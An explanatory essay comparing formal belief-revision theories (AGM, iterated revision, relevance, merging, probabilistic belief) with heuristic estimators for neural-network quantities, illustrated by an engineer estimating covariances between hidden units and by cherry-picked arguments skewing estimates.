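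Goldszmidt and Pearl's *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* distinguishes two kinds of report. One states how firmly to believe something "all things considered", and the other states how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief with "nothing else considered". In their example, we are fairly sure that Mary and Bill will not both come to a party. We notice that Mary is very well dressed, so we believe that she is coming and Bill will stay at home. Then someone tells us he has a strong hunch that Bill is coming.

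If the person with the hunch about Bill hasn't seen how Mary is dressed, we should shift our belief about Bill by the strength of his hunch. When the two clues are equally strong, we end up believing that one of the two is coming but not knowing which, regardless of the order in which the clues arrived. If he has taken into account everything we know, we should set our belief about Bill to the strength he reports and conclude that Mary is staying at home. If we had set our belief about Bill first and Mary second, we would have concluded that Mary was coming.

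Goldszmidt and Pearl point out that several "all things considered" reports have to be added to the calculation together, with a strength for every combination of the sentences the reports concern. They consider this hopeless when there are many observations. Shifts, by contrast, can be added one at a time.

Shifting avoids the three-line proof because it does not satisfy Success. If the engineer's two-sided rank for p is −2 and an argument for p adds 1, her rank rises to −1, so she has taken the argument into account but still disbelieves p.

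### Hearing the same argument twice

If the engineer mistakes a repeated argument for a new one, she applies the factor of 6 twice. Her odds go from 1/4 to 3/2 and then to 9, which is a probability of 0.9. If she had instead set her probability to 0.6 both times, the repetition would have had no effect.

Shifting a belief makes repetition count because the shift can be reversed. For example, someone who has multiplied her odds by 6 can undo this by dividing by 6. Suppose that applying a reversible update twice had the same effect as applying it once. Undoing one application in each case would then show that applying it once had the same effect as not applying it at all, so the update would never change anything.

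An AGM reasoner who revises by p twice in a row ends up with the same beliefs as if she had revised once, because under Vacuity she just adds p, which she already believes. But this holds only for immediate repetition. Suppose the engineer hears a's verdict, then b's, then a's again. She goes back to believing that X is above 3.5, although she has learned nothing new. The same happens if she sets a probability to 0.6, then 0.3, then 0.6 again. Christiano and colleagues' standard rules this out, because it applies to an argument repeated anywhere in the sequence.

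Immediate repetition can also change an AGM reasoner's later beliefs. Friedman and Halpern imagine someone who believes both p and q, but q more firmly. If she learns that they are not both true, she keeps q. But if somebody first tells her p, which she already believed, she may come to believe p more firmly than q and keep p instead. This seems reasonable if the message is new evidence for p, but not if it only repeats an old argument.

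The rank-based operator makes no such distinction. Suppose the engineer hears a and b once each and then learns that one of the two figures is wrong. She has no reason to prefer either, and the operator leaves her undecided between them. If a colleague tells her a twice before she hears b, the operator makes her belief in a one rank firmer. The repetition alone then leads her to keep a, reject b and estimate X at 4.

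A heuristic estimator avoids this because adding a to a set that already contains it changes nothing. However, a set removes only exact copies. If a colleague writes out argument a with its steps in another order, the set has two members, and the rule G has to treat them as support for the same covariance. Sparse covariance propagation does this by taking the union of the pairs listed in the arguments. Unlike a copy, an independent check adds evidence. If three people calculate Cov(h1,h2) separately and all get 0.5, a slip is less likely, but the engineer should count this as evidence that the calculation is sound, not as three correlations.

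| Method | Order invariance | Repetition invariance | Graded strength of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGM revision, single or repeated | No | Only for the beliefs themselves, after an immediate repeat | Not in the standard form |
| Setting a probability or rank | No | Only after an immediate repeat | Yes |
| Multiplying odds or shifting ranks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Estimating from a set of arguments | Yes | Yes | No, although the estimate is a number |

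### When the latest information should win

A defender of AGM can reply that later information often deserves priority. Konieczny traces the requirement to accept new information to the assumption that it is more reliable than the agent's existing beliefs. This assumption is sensible when, for example, a laboratory repeats a measurement with a better instrument. But Konieczny finds that several papers on repeated revision do not seem to distinguish increasingly recent information from increasingly reliable information.

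He reports an argument by Delgrande, Dubois and Lang that there is no reason to prefer the latest message if the world is not changing. If messages differ in reliability, each should carry a weight that reflects its reliability. A reliable message then counts for more than a less reliable one, even if it arrives first.

A later speaker may also have heard the earlier ones. Suppose one colleague knows only a and estimates X at 4, while another knows both a and b and estimates it at 3.2. If the engineer knows which arguments each colleague considered, she should prefer 3.2 because it takes more of them into account, and she doesn't need to know which estimate came last. She can also avoid a mistake that she couldn't correct by preferring one colleague to another. If a third colleague knows a and c and estimates X at 2.8, the estimate from all three arguments is 2, which is lower than 3.2, 2.8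 or any average of them.

Pettigrew and Weisberg give a case where the order should matter. A pundit gives a serious opinion if you consult him first, but if you consult his rival first, he is so insulted that he adopts wild views. The order changes both what he says and how much you should trust it. If you know he was insulted, you can take this into account without a rule that favors the first or last speaker.

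The other argument for giving priority to later information is that the world may have changed. Logicians often use "revision" only for learning more about an unchanged world, and "update" for keeping up with a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with someone who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she learns that there is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If she learns that somebody has since put a book on the table, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there.

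Konieczny explains the difference in terms of worlds. Revision selects the most plausible worlds that fit the new information, so the world with only a magazine drops out. Update takes each world the reasoner considered possible and changes it as little as necessary to make the new information true. The world with only a magazine becomes a world with both, while the world with only a book stays as it is. After the update, the reasoner therefore has no opinion about whether the magazine is there.

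Katsuno and Mendelzon, who clarified this distinction and proposed postulates for update, also suggested attaching a time to each sentence. This removes the apparent conflict between old and new information. "Cov(h1,h2) is 0.5 at training step 1,000" and "Cov(h1,h2) is 0.1 at training step 2,000" can both be true, and the engineer can accept them in either order. If a colleague sends the older result late, she can see from its training step that it does not replace the newer one, whereas a rule that always favors the latest message would wrongly replace it.

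She doesn't always have this information. If a message has no date, its arrival time is some evidence of when it was true, and preferring the latest message may be the best she can do. But arguments a, b and c are about one network with fixed weights, so the order in which they arrive is no evidence about the covariances.

### Rejecting and merging inputs

Logicians have also tried giving up Success, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a textbook and a much lighter novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't abandon her theory after one trial, but she might after several.

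In non-prioritized revision, the reasoner does not have to accept every input. There are several versions:

- In semi-revision, she adds the new sentence to her belief base and then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some of the beliefs it contradicts.
- In screened revision, which David Makinson proposed, she rejects any input that contradicts a protected core of beliefs.
- In credibility-limited revision, she accepts only sentences from a set she considers credible and ignores the rest.
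- In selective revision, she can accept part of an input and reject the remainder.

Giving up Success makes order invariance possible but does not guarantee it. If the engineer considers "above" and "not above" equally credible, and neither contradicts her core beliefs, she accepts each verdict as it arrives and still ends up believing the last one. If she uses semi-revision and always prefers what she already believes, she keeps the first verdict.

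Merging treats the reasoner's old beliefs and the new information as equals, so merging k with p gives the same result as merging p with k. In a longer series, however, the order can still affect the result. If the engineer merges "above" with "not above", she is left with no opinion, and merging that with another "above" leads her to believe "above". But if she merges the two "above" verdicts first, then merging the result with "not above" leaves her with no opinion. Splitting the difference between probabilities had the same fault.

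The merging operators that Konieczny describes take all the inputs together, so their order has no effect. Copies can still count separately, because different people may hold the same beliefs. Under a majority rule, for example, two verdicts of "above" and one of "not above" give "above". Counting copies separately is appropriate for independent witnesses, but not for two colleagues who have read the same calculation.

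Merging verdicts also discards information. When one colleague says "above" and the other says "not above", the engineer cannot side with either, because one of Konieczny's postulates requires fairness between two inputs. But arguments a and b together give an estimate of 3.2, which is enough to decide between the verdicts.

If she instead merges the arguments' conclusions and gives her presumptions the same weight, the presumption that Cov(h1,h2) is 0 ties with the calculation that it is 0.5, and she has no figure for it. She can avoid the tie by using Delgrande, Dubois and Lang's framework, in which a sentence with a greater weight prevails over any number of conflicting sentences with smaller weights. If she gives the arguments more weight than the presumptions, she accepts both calculated covariances, still presumes that the third is 0, and gets 3.2 whatever the order of the arguments.

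Konieczny reports that the two extreme cases of this framework are ordinary merging, in which all inputs have the same weight, and repeated revision, in which each new input outweighs the earlier ones. The engineer's case lies between them, because her calculations outweigh her presumptions but not each other. Like a heuristic estimator, she has to keep the inputs, not just the beliefs they lead to. But weighted merging, like AGM revision, gives her no estimate when she learns only that Cov(h1,h2) is not 0.

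## Whether a new argument should change as little as possible

The engineer has to decide how much each new argument should change her opinion. Under AGM, she should change it as little as possible. She could take this to mean keeping every belief compatible with the new information, keeping her beliefs about unrelated matters, or keeping the ordering of worlds that guides her later revisions. If she follows one of these policies, she may violate another.

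### Whether AGM minimizes change

Hans Rott has argued that AGM does not minimize change. For example, the observer believes that h1 and h2 are uncorrelated and that h2 and h3 are uncorrelated, then learns that at least one of these beliefs is false. If equivalent sentences count as one, her language can express sixteen propositions, and she starts by believing eight of them. Eight of her opinions change whether she gives up only the belief about h1 and h2 (losing four beliefs and gaining four) or discards everything except the new information and its consequences (losing seven and gaining one).

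The same trade-off arises whenever new information p contradicts a consistent belief set K. Suppose she could adopt either of two consistent belief sets that contain p, and only one of them also contains r.

- The set with r keeps an old belief, "p is false or r is true", which K contained because it contained "p is false". The other set has lost this belief, since together with p it would imply r.
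- The set with r also has a new belief, "p and r", which neither K nor the other set contains.

So neither set differs from K only in ways that the other does too, and neither is the smaller change.

Counting only lost beliefs doesn't help, because a reasoner who loses as few as possible ends up with an opinion on every question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Recovery as the postulate that prevents unnecessary losses, but Recovery makes no difference to revision. Vacuity is the only basic postulate for revision that protects old beliefs, and it does so only when the new information is compatible with all of them.

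### Keeping every compatible belief

An estimate may need to change more than even this limited protection allows. Christiano and colleagues imagine an argument showing that a logic circuit outputs 1 exactly when k intermediate bits are all 1. Each bit is 1 half the time, and nobody knows of any relation among them, so the estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 is 2⁻ᵏ. A second argument then shows that two of the bits are almost always equal. Those two now count as roughly one bit, so the estimate roughly doubles. With ten bits, it rises from 1/1,024 to about 1/512.

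If the engineer believed the bits were independent, this is an ordinary revision. The second argument contradicts her belief, so she replaces the belief and recalculates.

Suppose instead that she used independence only as a default to reach the figure of 1/1,024, and that she believes the figure but not the default. The second argument does not contradict the figure, because unknown relations among the other bits could exactly offset the agreement between these two. Vacuity therefore requires her to keep 1/1,024 and conclude that the other bits do offset the agreement. This is the same mistake as keeping "X = 3" after argument a and concluding that the other two covariances add up to −0.5.

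She could keep Vacuity by saying that she never believed the figure and only offered it as her best guess. Then the argument overturns no belief, but the estimate is not in K, so a theory about K doesn't describe how the estimate changes. She also can't always count the default among her beliefs. For example, a mathematician may be confident that there are infinitely many twin primes while knowing that "x is prime" and "x+2 is prime" are not exactly independent.

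Christiano and colleagues also want some estimates to resist change, but for a different reason. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. The chance that a random input produces 256 zeros is about 2⁻²⁵⁶ if one presumes that the bits are independent. Arguments that move this estimate by about that much are easy to find. An argument that moved it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis, so they would suspect the argument. Their suspicion would depend on how hard people have already looked for such an argument, regardless of whether it is compatible with what they believe.

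### Belief as high probability

Vacuity can also fail without any defaults, if believing something means considering it probable enough. Suppose the engineer believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.85. Let p be "X is not above 3.5" and q be "h1 and h2 are correlated". She gives the combinations these probabilities:

| | Correlated (q) | Not correlated |
|---|---|---|
| X not above 3.5 (p) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
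| X above 3.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

She believes p, which has probability 0.9. She has no belief about q, since neither q nor its negation has a probability of at least 0.85. When she learns q, the probability of p falls to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and she stops believing that the alarm should stay silent. Yet q was compatible with everything she believed, so Vacuity required her to keep believing p.

In such a case, conditioning never gives her a belief that AGM forbids. If h has a probability of at least 0.85 given e, then "e is false or h is true" was at least that probable before she learned e. So she already believed it, and h follows from her old beliefs and the new information. She can, however, lose beliefs that an AGM reasoner would keep.

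The philosophers Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proved that, under a few mild conditions, no rule for turning probabilities into beliefs can both agree with conditioning and satisfy AGM. They prefer to give up Vacuity. Their rule, which goes back to Isaac Levi, rejects any possibility that is less probable than the most probable one by more than some factor.

With a factor of 5, the engineer at first rejects the possibility that X is above 3.5, because it is seven times less probable than the leading one. After she learns q, it is half as probable as the new leading one, so she no longer rejects it and stops believing p. But under this rule she never loses a belief by learning something she already believed, whereas with a fixed threshold she can. For example, if two sentences each have probability 0.86 and their conjunction has probability 0.72, learning one lowers the other to 0.84, so she would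 stop believing it if the threshold were 0.85.

Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson found that Vacuity is guaranteed to hold for thresholds up to about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, if a reasoner's beliefs are consistent and closed under consequence before she conditions on something compatible with them.

1. Any possibility that her beliefs leave open has a probability above 1 − t. Otherwise its negation would reach the threshold, and she would have ruled it out.
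2. If only one possibility is open, compatible information cannot rule it out, so it can only become more probable.
3. The worst case is that two are open and the new information eliminates one of them, but none of the possibilities she had ruled out. Those had a total probability below 1 − 2(1 − t), which is 2t − 1.
4. The probability of her old beliefs is now above (1 − t)/((1 − t) + (2t − 1)), which simplifies to (1 − t)/t. This is at least t as long as t² + t is no more than 1, which means that t is no more than about 0.618.

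At 0.85 she has no such guarantee. A lower threshold would restore it, but she would then have to believe things she considers only 62% likely. Her beliefs also have to be closed to begin with, and they often won't be. For example, she can believe each of the 32,640 presumptions in a wide layer but not their conjunction. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, after a person who believes of each ticket that it will lose but knows that one will win.

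Hannes Leitgeb proposes believing only what is stable. In one version, the reasoner's beliefs taken together must remain more probable than not whatever compatible information she receives. The engineer's belief in p passes this test because p still has a probability of 0.67 after she learns q, the least favorable thing she could learn. If she requires only that her beliefs be more probable than not, she keeps believing p and satisfies Vacuity.

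A drawback is that her beliefs depend on how finely she divides the possibilities. Suppose X can be above 3.5 only if the correlation is positive, and she splits the 0.2 in the table into 0.08 for a positive correlation and 0.12 for a negative one. Learning that the correlation is positive would now reduce p to 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. So p is not stable under this finer division, although her original probabilities have not changed. In a layer of 256 units, each fully described possibility is extremely improbable, so hardly anything short of certainty would be stable. Leitgeb's approach is better suited to a few broad alternatives than to thousands of presumptions.

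### Keeping beliefs about unrelated matters

A more modest policy is to leave alone any beliefs unrelated to the new information. *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2020) repeats an example from Darwiche and Pearl. We meet a woman who sounds smart and looks rich, so we believe she is both. We then get evidence that she isn't smart, and later learn that the evidence was wrong. None of this should affect our belief that she is rich, but the AGM postulates allow us to lose it.

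The logician Rohit Parikh proposed an axiom that would prevent this. Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki, in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*, state it roughly as follows. Suppose K consists of the consequences of two sentences x and y that have no vocabulary in common, and the new information p uses only the vocabulary of x. Then

K\*p = Cn((x∘p) ∧ y)

where ∘ is a revision function for the vocabulary of x. The reasoner revises x and carries y over unchanged. The axiom is consistent with all the AGM postulates, but it rules out the drastic revision in which she discards everything when she is surprised.

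Parikh's axiom is close to the standard for heuristic estimators that an irrelevant argument should not change an estimate. That standard is informal, while the axiom uses vocabulary to define exactly what counts as irrelevant. However, the axiom applies only when the belief set K divides into parts that share no vocabulary, and it protects beliefs rather than numerical estimates.

The axiom works well for the engineer if her vocabulary consists of the three covariances and she treats X as shorthand for the formula. Her presumptions then form three separate parts. Argument a concerns only one of them, so the axiom requires her to keep the other two, and her estimate becomes 4. The AGM postulates alone did not guarantee this.

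But suppose she treats "X = 3" as a sentence with its own vocabulary and the formula as another belief. The formula follows from "X = 3" and the three beliefs that each covariance is 0, so her belief set splits into four separate parts, one of which is "X = 3". X does not appear in argument a, so the axiom requires her to keep "X = 3" and give up the formula. Whether the axiom helps her therefore depends on a choice of vocabulary that has nothing to do with the network.

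The axiom also prevents her from generalizing. If she presumes that 1,001 covariances are 0 and then learns that the first 1,000 are all 0.1, she must still presume that the last is 0. This is absurd for someone who learns from examples. But Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that reasons only from structure to behave this way, as with the estimate of 100/2ⁿ after a hundred outputs of 1.

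### Relevance and repeated revision

Peppas and colleagues proved that, given the AGM postulates, Parikh's axiom is inconsistent with each of the four Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Their proof used a single belief set in a language with three atomic sentences. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, extended the result to any finite vocabulary and any belief set that divides into independent parts.

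The proof translates the axiom into a condition on the ordering of worlds. If a reasoner has an opinion on every question, a world that departs from her beliefs on some matters must be more plausible than a world that departs on those matters and more. The observer's four worlds are enough to show the conflict. She starts out believing that neither pair of units is correlated, then learns something that leads her to believe that only h1 and h2 are correlated.

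| World | Departs from her old beliefs on | Departs from her new beliefs on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pair correlated | nothing | h1 and h2 |
| Only h1 and h2 correlated | h1 and h2 | nothing |
| Only h2 and h3 correlated | h2 and h3 | both pairs |
| Both pairs correlated | both pairs | h2 and h3 |

Before the revision, "only h2 and h3" has to be more plausible than "both pairs". Afterwards, it has to be less plausible. So relevance requires these two worlds to change places, and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates forbid the change for several kinds of input:

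- If she learns "h1 and h2 are correlated, and h2 and h3 are not", the input is false in both worlds, and C2 requires them to keep their order.
- If she learns "at least one pair is correlated", it is true in both worlds, and C1 requires them to keep their order.
- If she learns "exactly one pair is correlated", it is true in "only h2 and h3" and false in "both pairs". C3 and C4 each prevent the first world from falling behind the second.

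The last two cases require that she already found a correlation between h1 and h2 more plausible than one between h2 and h3, because otherwise the input would not lead her to the new beliefs in the table. The conflict with C2, however, arises for every initial ordering that satisfies Parikh's axiom. Aravanis and colleagues show that the conflict also arises when a belief set concerns only part of the vocabulary and leaves at least two atomic sentences entirely open.

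There is no conflict if she learns only that h1 and h2 are correlated. That is true in "both pairs" and false in "only h2 and h3", so the postulates allow the first to overtake the second.

Neither C2 nor Parikh's axiom is right in every case. Suppose a colleague reports that h1 and h2 are correlated and that h2 and h3 are not, and the observer later learns that h2 and h3 are correlated. Under C2, she forgets the entire report, as she did with the adder and the multiplier. Under Parikh's axiom, she can still believe that h1 and h2 are correlated, which is clearly better.

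Now suppose the colleague reports only that at least one pair is correlated. The observer concludes that it is h1 and h2, because she was more confident that the other pair was uncorrelated. Then she learns that h2 and h3 are correlated. This accounts for the report, so she no longer has a reason to think that h1 and h2 are correlated too. Under C1 she drops that belief, whereas Parikh's axiom requires her to keep it, even though she held it only because she was wrong about h2 and h3.

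In both stories, she has the same belief set just before the last piece of information arrives. The stories differ in whether someone told her that h1 and h2 are correlated or she inferred it from her belief about h2 and h3, and a belief set does not record this. If she keeps her presumptions and each part of each report as separate items, and works out her beliefs again from them, she gets the right answer both times.

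Aravanis and colleagues point out that Parikh's axiom also conflicts with the Independence postulate, and with Spohn's rule for ranks when a reasoner uses it for revision. An older method, by Mukesh Dalal, satisfies Parikh's axiom and so violates the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. It ranks each world by how many atomic sentences have a different truth value in the nearest world that fits the current beliefs. The engineer's count of failed presumptions is a ranking of this type, except that Dalal's method restarts the count from her new beliefs after every revision.

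Dalal's method works well when adapted to her three covariances. Arguments a, b and c take her estimate from 3 to 4, 3.2 and 2. If a and b arrive in a single message and she then learns that Cov(h1,h2) is 0, she keeps the −0.4 and arrives at 2.2. But the method depends only on current beliefs, so it leaves Ann and Ben both with no opinion about q, when they should draw opposite conclusions.

In 2019 Aravanis and colleagues left it to future work to reconcile relevance with repeated revision, either by weakening some of the postulates or by starting from an entirely new approach. The observer's two stories suggest that weakening only the relevance axiom or only C2 would not be enough. The axiom needs an exception for beliefs that depend on one another, and C2 needs one for messages with separable parts. Both exceptions require information about reasons, which an ordering of worlds does not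 contain.

### Keeping what no argument mentions

The remaining policy is to preserve the ordering of worlds, which natural revision does as far as AGM allows. But under natural revision, the engineer forgot argument a when she heard b, so preserving the ordering can make her lose beliefs she had good reason to keep.

A heuristic estimator has no ordering of worlds, but it has defaults, and a cautious estimator might leave every default in place until an argument mentions it. Christiano and colleagues show that this can produce an impossible estimate. Suppose h1, h2 and h3 each have mean 0 and variance 1, as before, but two arguments now show that Cov(h1,h2) and Cov(h2,h3) are both 0.9. Nobody has mentioned Cov(h1,h3). The engineer wants the average of (h1 − 2h2 + h3)². Multiplying out the square gives

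1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × Cov(h1,h3) = −1.2 + 2 × Cov(h1,h3)

If she leaves the last covariance at its default of 0, she estimates the average of a square at −1.2, even though a square is never negative.

If h1 and h3 both follow h2 so closely, they have to resemble each other, and their covariance must lie between 0.62 and 1. The default is outside this range, so she has to change it to make her estimates coherent, even though neither argument was about that covariance.

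Changing her estimate of the covariance as little as possible, from 0 to 0.62, would commit her to a strong claim about the network for which she has no evidence. The average of the square would then be 0.04, which is possible, but a covariance of exactly 0.62 would mean that h1 + h3 equals 1.8 × h2 on practically every input.

Christiano and colleagues favor 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the value in the distribution with the greatest entropy. The average of the square is then 0.42. With this value, h1 and h3 are related only through h2. The mathematician Terence Tao similarly recommends presuming that events with a known correlation are independent once one accounts for whatever causes the correlation. The engineer changes the number but still does not presume relations that nobody has pointed out.

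| Cov(h1,h3) | Average of (h1 − 2h2 + h3)² | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | The old number |
| 0.62 | 0.04 | As much of the old number as coherence allows |
| 0.81 | 0.42 | The presumption of no further relation |

Either argument alone would have left the third covariance at 0, since 0.9 × 0 = 0. An argument about h1 and h2 can therefore be irrelevant to the covariance of h1 and h3 until another argument connects h2 to h3, and we can't tell this from the variables the first argument mentions. Parikh's axiom doesn't cover this case because it assumes that atomic sentences can be true or false in any combination, whereas some combinations of covariances are impossible.

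The comparison with preserving an ordering is only an analogy. In both cases, the engineer tries to protect what guides her judgments from information that does not directly concern it. But a list of covariances does not rank worlds, and an ordering could not have led to this mistake, because no possible world has covariances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 for her to rank as most plausible. An AGM reasoner is logically omniscient and would have rejected the combination at once, but the AGM postulates would not have told her whether to replace the 0 with 0.62, 0.81 or 1.

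In larger networks, a few arguments can affect many defaults. If four arguments give each neighboring pair in a chain of five units a covariance of 0.9, the other six covariances have to change too. The estimated variance of h1 − h2 + h3 − h4 + h5 is −2.2 if those six stay at 0, and about 1 if they take their maximum-entropy values. For a chain like this, an algorithm can find the better estimate in time proportional to the number of units.

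Higher-order relations are harder to repair. Suppose a quantity has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, its third and fifth cumulants are 0, and the sixth is unspecified. If the estimator sets the sixth cumulant to 0, its estimate for the average of the quantity's sixth power is 1,515. But the fourth power averages 103, and since the variance is 1, the sixth power must average at least 103², or 10,609. Maximum entropy gives no answer here, because no distribution with these cumulants has the greatest entropy. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no general way to fill in such missing values coherently without an exponential increase in computing time.

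## Whether a long series of revisions approaches the truth

A method that revises too much or too little at one step may still reach the right answer in the end. The true variance in the engineer's network is 2, and her estimate starts at 3. Argument a raises it to 4, which doubles her error even though the argument is correct. Arguments b and c, which are also correct, then lower it to 3.2 and finally to 2.

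In each of the six possible orders, exactly one of the three arguments makes her estimate worse. If she hears b first, her estimate is 2.2, and the next argument moves it further from 2, to 3.2 if it is a or to 1 if it is c. If she hears c first, her estimate is 1.8 and then moves to 2.8 or 1.

### Why steady improvement is too much to ask

Christiano and colleagues considered requiring that a new argument π never take an estimate further from the true value:

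|G(X | S ∪ {π}) − X| ≤ |G(X | S) − X|

They don't require each revision to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because they expect even an ideal estimator to violate that requirement. In their example, A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimate of A + B + C starts at 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2.

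A cleverer estimator could not do better with only this proof. If A is 1, the sum could be 3, 1 or −1. Raising the estimate from 0 makes it worse if the sum is −1, and lowering it makes it worse if the sum is 1 or 3, so the only way to be sure of not making it worse is to ignore the proof and leave the estimate at 0.

If B and C are each as likely to be 1 as −1, raising the estimate to 1 lowers the mean squared error from 3 to 2, although it makes the estimate worse in one case out of four. Revision also made the estimate worse for the twenty square-root digits, where the argument raised it from 90 to 90.5 although the true sum is 78.

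### Choosing which arguments to reveal

So far the harm has come from bad luck, but a colleague who wants the alarm to go off can set it off deliberately by showing the engineer argument a and withholding b and c.

He can do far more damage in a wide layer. Suppose that about half of the 32,640 covariances among 256 units are 0.06 and the rest are −0.06, so that they nearly cancel. The variance of the sum of all the units is then close to 256, which is also the estimate with no arguments. If he reports only the positive covariances, and reports each of them correctly, an estimator that leaves the others at 0 arrives at

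256 + 2 × 16,320 × 0.06 ≈ 2,214

In an appendix on cherry-picked arguments, Christiano and colleagues show that matters can be worse still for an infinite sum. Let

X = f(1)/1^s + f(2)/2^s + f(3)/3^s + …

where each f(x) is 1 or −1 and s is a fixed number between 1/2 and 1. The estimator sees no pattern in the signs. It counts each term as 0 until an argument calculates it, so its estimate is the sum of the terms that someone has revealed.

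If the signs are like independent coin tosses, the variance of X is the sum of 1/x^(2s) over all x. That sum is finite because 2s is greater than 1, so X is finite with probability 1. When s is 2/3, for example, the variance is about 3.6, so X typically lies within about 2 of zero. But because s is less than 1, the positive terms add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity. Someone who reveals only positive terms can therefore drive the estimate as high as he likes. With s = 2/3, about 200 well-chosen terms take it above 10, and about 150,000 take it above 100. Someone else can then reveal negative terms to drive it as low as she likes, and neither person will run out of terms.

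Order invariance does not protect against this, because the harm comes from the choice of terms. If a colleague reveals the terms in numerical order, whatever their signs, the same estimator converges to X.

Requiring him to reveal every term eventually would not be enough. By Riemann's rearrangement theorem, he can order the terms of such a series so that each one appears at some point and the running total still approaches 10, or any other number. This is consistent with order invariance, which applies only when two people have received the same set of arguments. Someone who gets the terms in numerical order and someone who gets them in the order he chooses may never have the same set.

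Christiano and colleagues also consider a debate, in which one side tries to raise the estimate, the other tries to lower it, and they take turns. Suppose now that each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that its average is still 0. Each side reveals the largest term it has left. The side that wants a high estimate has fewer terms, but each is worth twice as much. Its kth term is at about position 3k in the series, and its opponent's is at about position 3k/2, so round k changes the estimate by about

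2/(3k)^s − 1/(3k/2)^s = (2 − 2^s)/3^s × 1/k^s

This is always positive, and its sum over all rounds is infinite, so the estimate goes to infinity even though both sides play as well as they can. With s = 2/3, the estimate reaches about 60 after a million rounds, although X is typically within 3 of zero.

Provable limits on the quantity do not help either. In the earlier example with signs of 1 and −1 and s = 2/3, let Y be X cut off at −1 and 1, so that any total above 1 counts as 1 and any total below −1 counts as −1. After one person reveals terms that add up to less than −100, the estimator assigns very little probability to the remaining terms making up the difference, so its estimate of Y is close to −1. Her opponent can then reveal enough positive terms to bring the total above 100 and the estimate close to 1. They can keep alternating forever, whatever the true value of Y.

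To deal with selected arguments, the engineer would have to reason about how her colleague selected them. If she knows that he looked for the argument that would raise her estimate most, she should take into account that he found nothing stronger. A heuristic estimator can't do this because it receives only the set of arguments. Christiano and colleagues still consider its estimates reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and they think only badly behaved quantities fail to converge. If the failure affected arbitrary quantities, they say, it would call the whole project into question.

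The wide layer suggests that selecting which terms to include can cause problems in practice even when convergence does not, since leaving some terms out of a finite sum of small, nearly cancelling terms can produce a large error. The engineer can guard against this simply by choosing which pairs of units to examine before anyone calculates their covariances.

### Soundness and the last arguer

A more modest requirement is that bad arguments should never defeat a true statement permanently. Let G(φ | S) be the estimated probability that a statement φ is true. Christiano and colleagues call φ heuristically plausible if

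inf_S sup_{T ⊇ S} G(φ | T) > 0

For a given set S, the part beginning with "sup" is the highest probability reachable by adding arguments to S. Under the formula, this probability must stay above some fixed positive number, whatever S contains. An estimator is sound if every true statement is heuristically plausible.

Requiring only a probability above 0 for true statements is more demanding than it looks. If every whole number has some property, but the estimator gives each number a 99% chance of having it and presumes that the cases are independent, it will assign a probability of 0 to the true statement that they all do. To be sound, the estimator must be open to some argument that makes the property almost certain for large numbers. Christiano and colleagues summarize the idea as "everything happens for a reason".

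As an example of a pattern with a reason, Christiano and colleagues cite Pafnuty Chebyshev's 1853 observation that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians later found a heuristic explanation. Primes and their powers together should divide evenly between the two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so the primes themselves have to leave 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied patterns of this sort now have an adequate explanation, if heuristic arguments count as well as proofs.

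Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For example, an estimator could adopt the conclusion of the longest argument it has received. This estimator is sound because, whatever anyone has said against a true statement, somebody can restore it with a longer argument in its favor. But somebody else can restore a false statement in the same way. The last person to speak can always win, as with an AGM reasoner who revises by her colleagues' verdicts. The estimator still satisfies order invariance, because which argument is longest depends only on the set of arguments received.

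An estimator can also be sound because it never gives a statement probability 0 without a disproof, or because it accepts a long run of confirmed cases as evidence. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider soundness interesting only for estimators that reason from structure and meet their other standards. Soundness is also trivial for a finite network, since checking every input amounts to a proof. The engineer wants to know whether a short argument would be enough to correct her, and soundness doesn't guarantee that it would.

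### Finding the true world in the limit

Formal learning theory, which studies whether a method of forming beliefs eventually arrives at the truth, provides convergence theorems for belief revision. Kelly (1998) applied it to the revision methods of Spohn, Boutilier, Darwiche and Pearl, and others, and found that their power to learn depends sharply on their details. Some strict ways of minimizing change lead to "inductive amnesia", in which a reasoner can predict the future only if she cannot remember the past.

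In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019) compare lexicographic revision, natural revision (which they call minimal) and conditioning, which here means deleting every world in which the new information is false. A reasoner starts with a plausibility ordering over a finite or countable set of worlds and receives an endless stream of observations. The stream is sound, meaning that every observation is true, and complete, meaning that every true observation she could make eventually appears. She identifies the true world in the limit if, from some point on, it is the only one she considers most plausible, whether or not she knows she has reached that point.

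Baltag and colleagues call a method universal if it can learn whatever any method can learn, provided the reasoner starts with a suitable ordering. They prove that conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal and that natural revision is not.

Their counterexample has three worlds, which can be illustrated with correlations between hidden units. Let p be "h1 and h2 are correlated" and q be "h2 and h3 are correlated". The observer knows that at least one is true, so the possible worlds are "only p", "only q" and "both". She can learn that a pair is correlated but never that it isn't.

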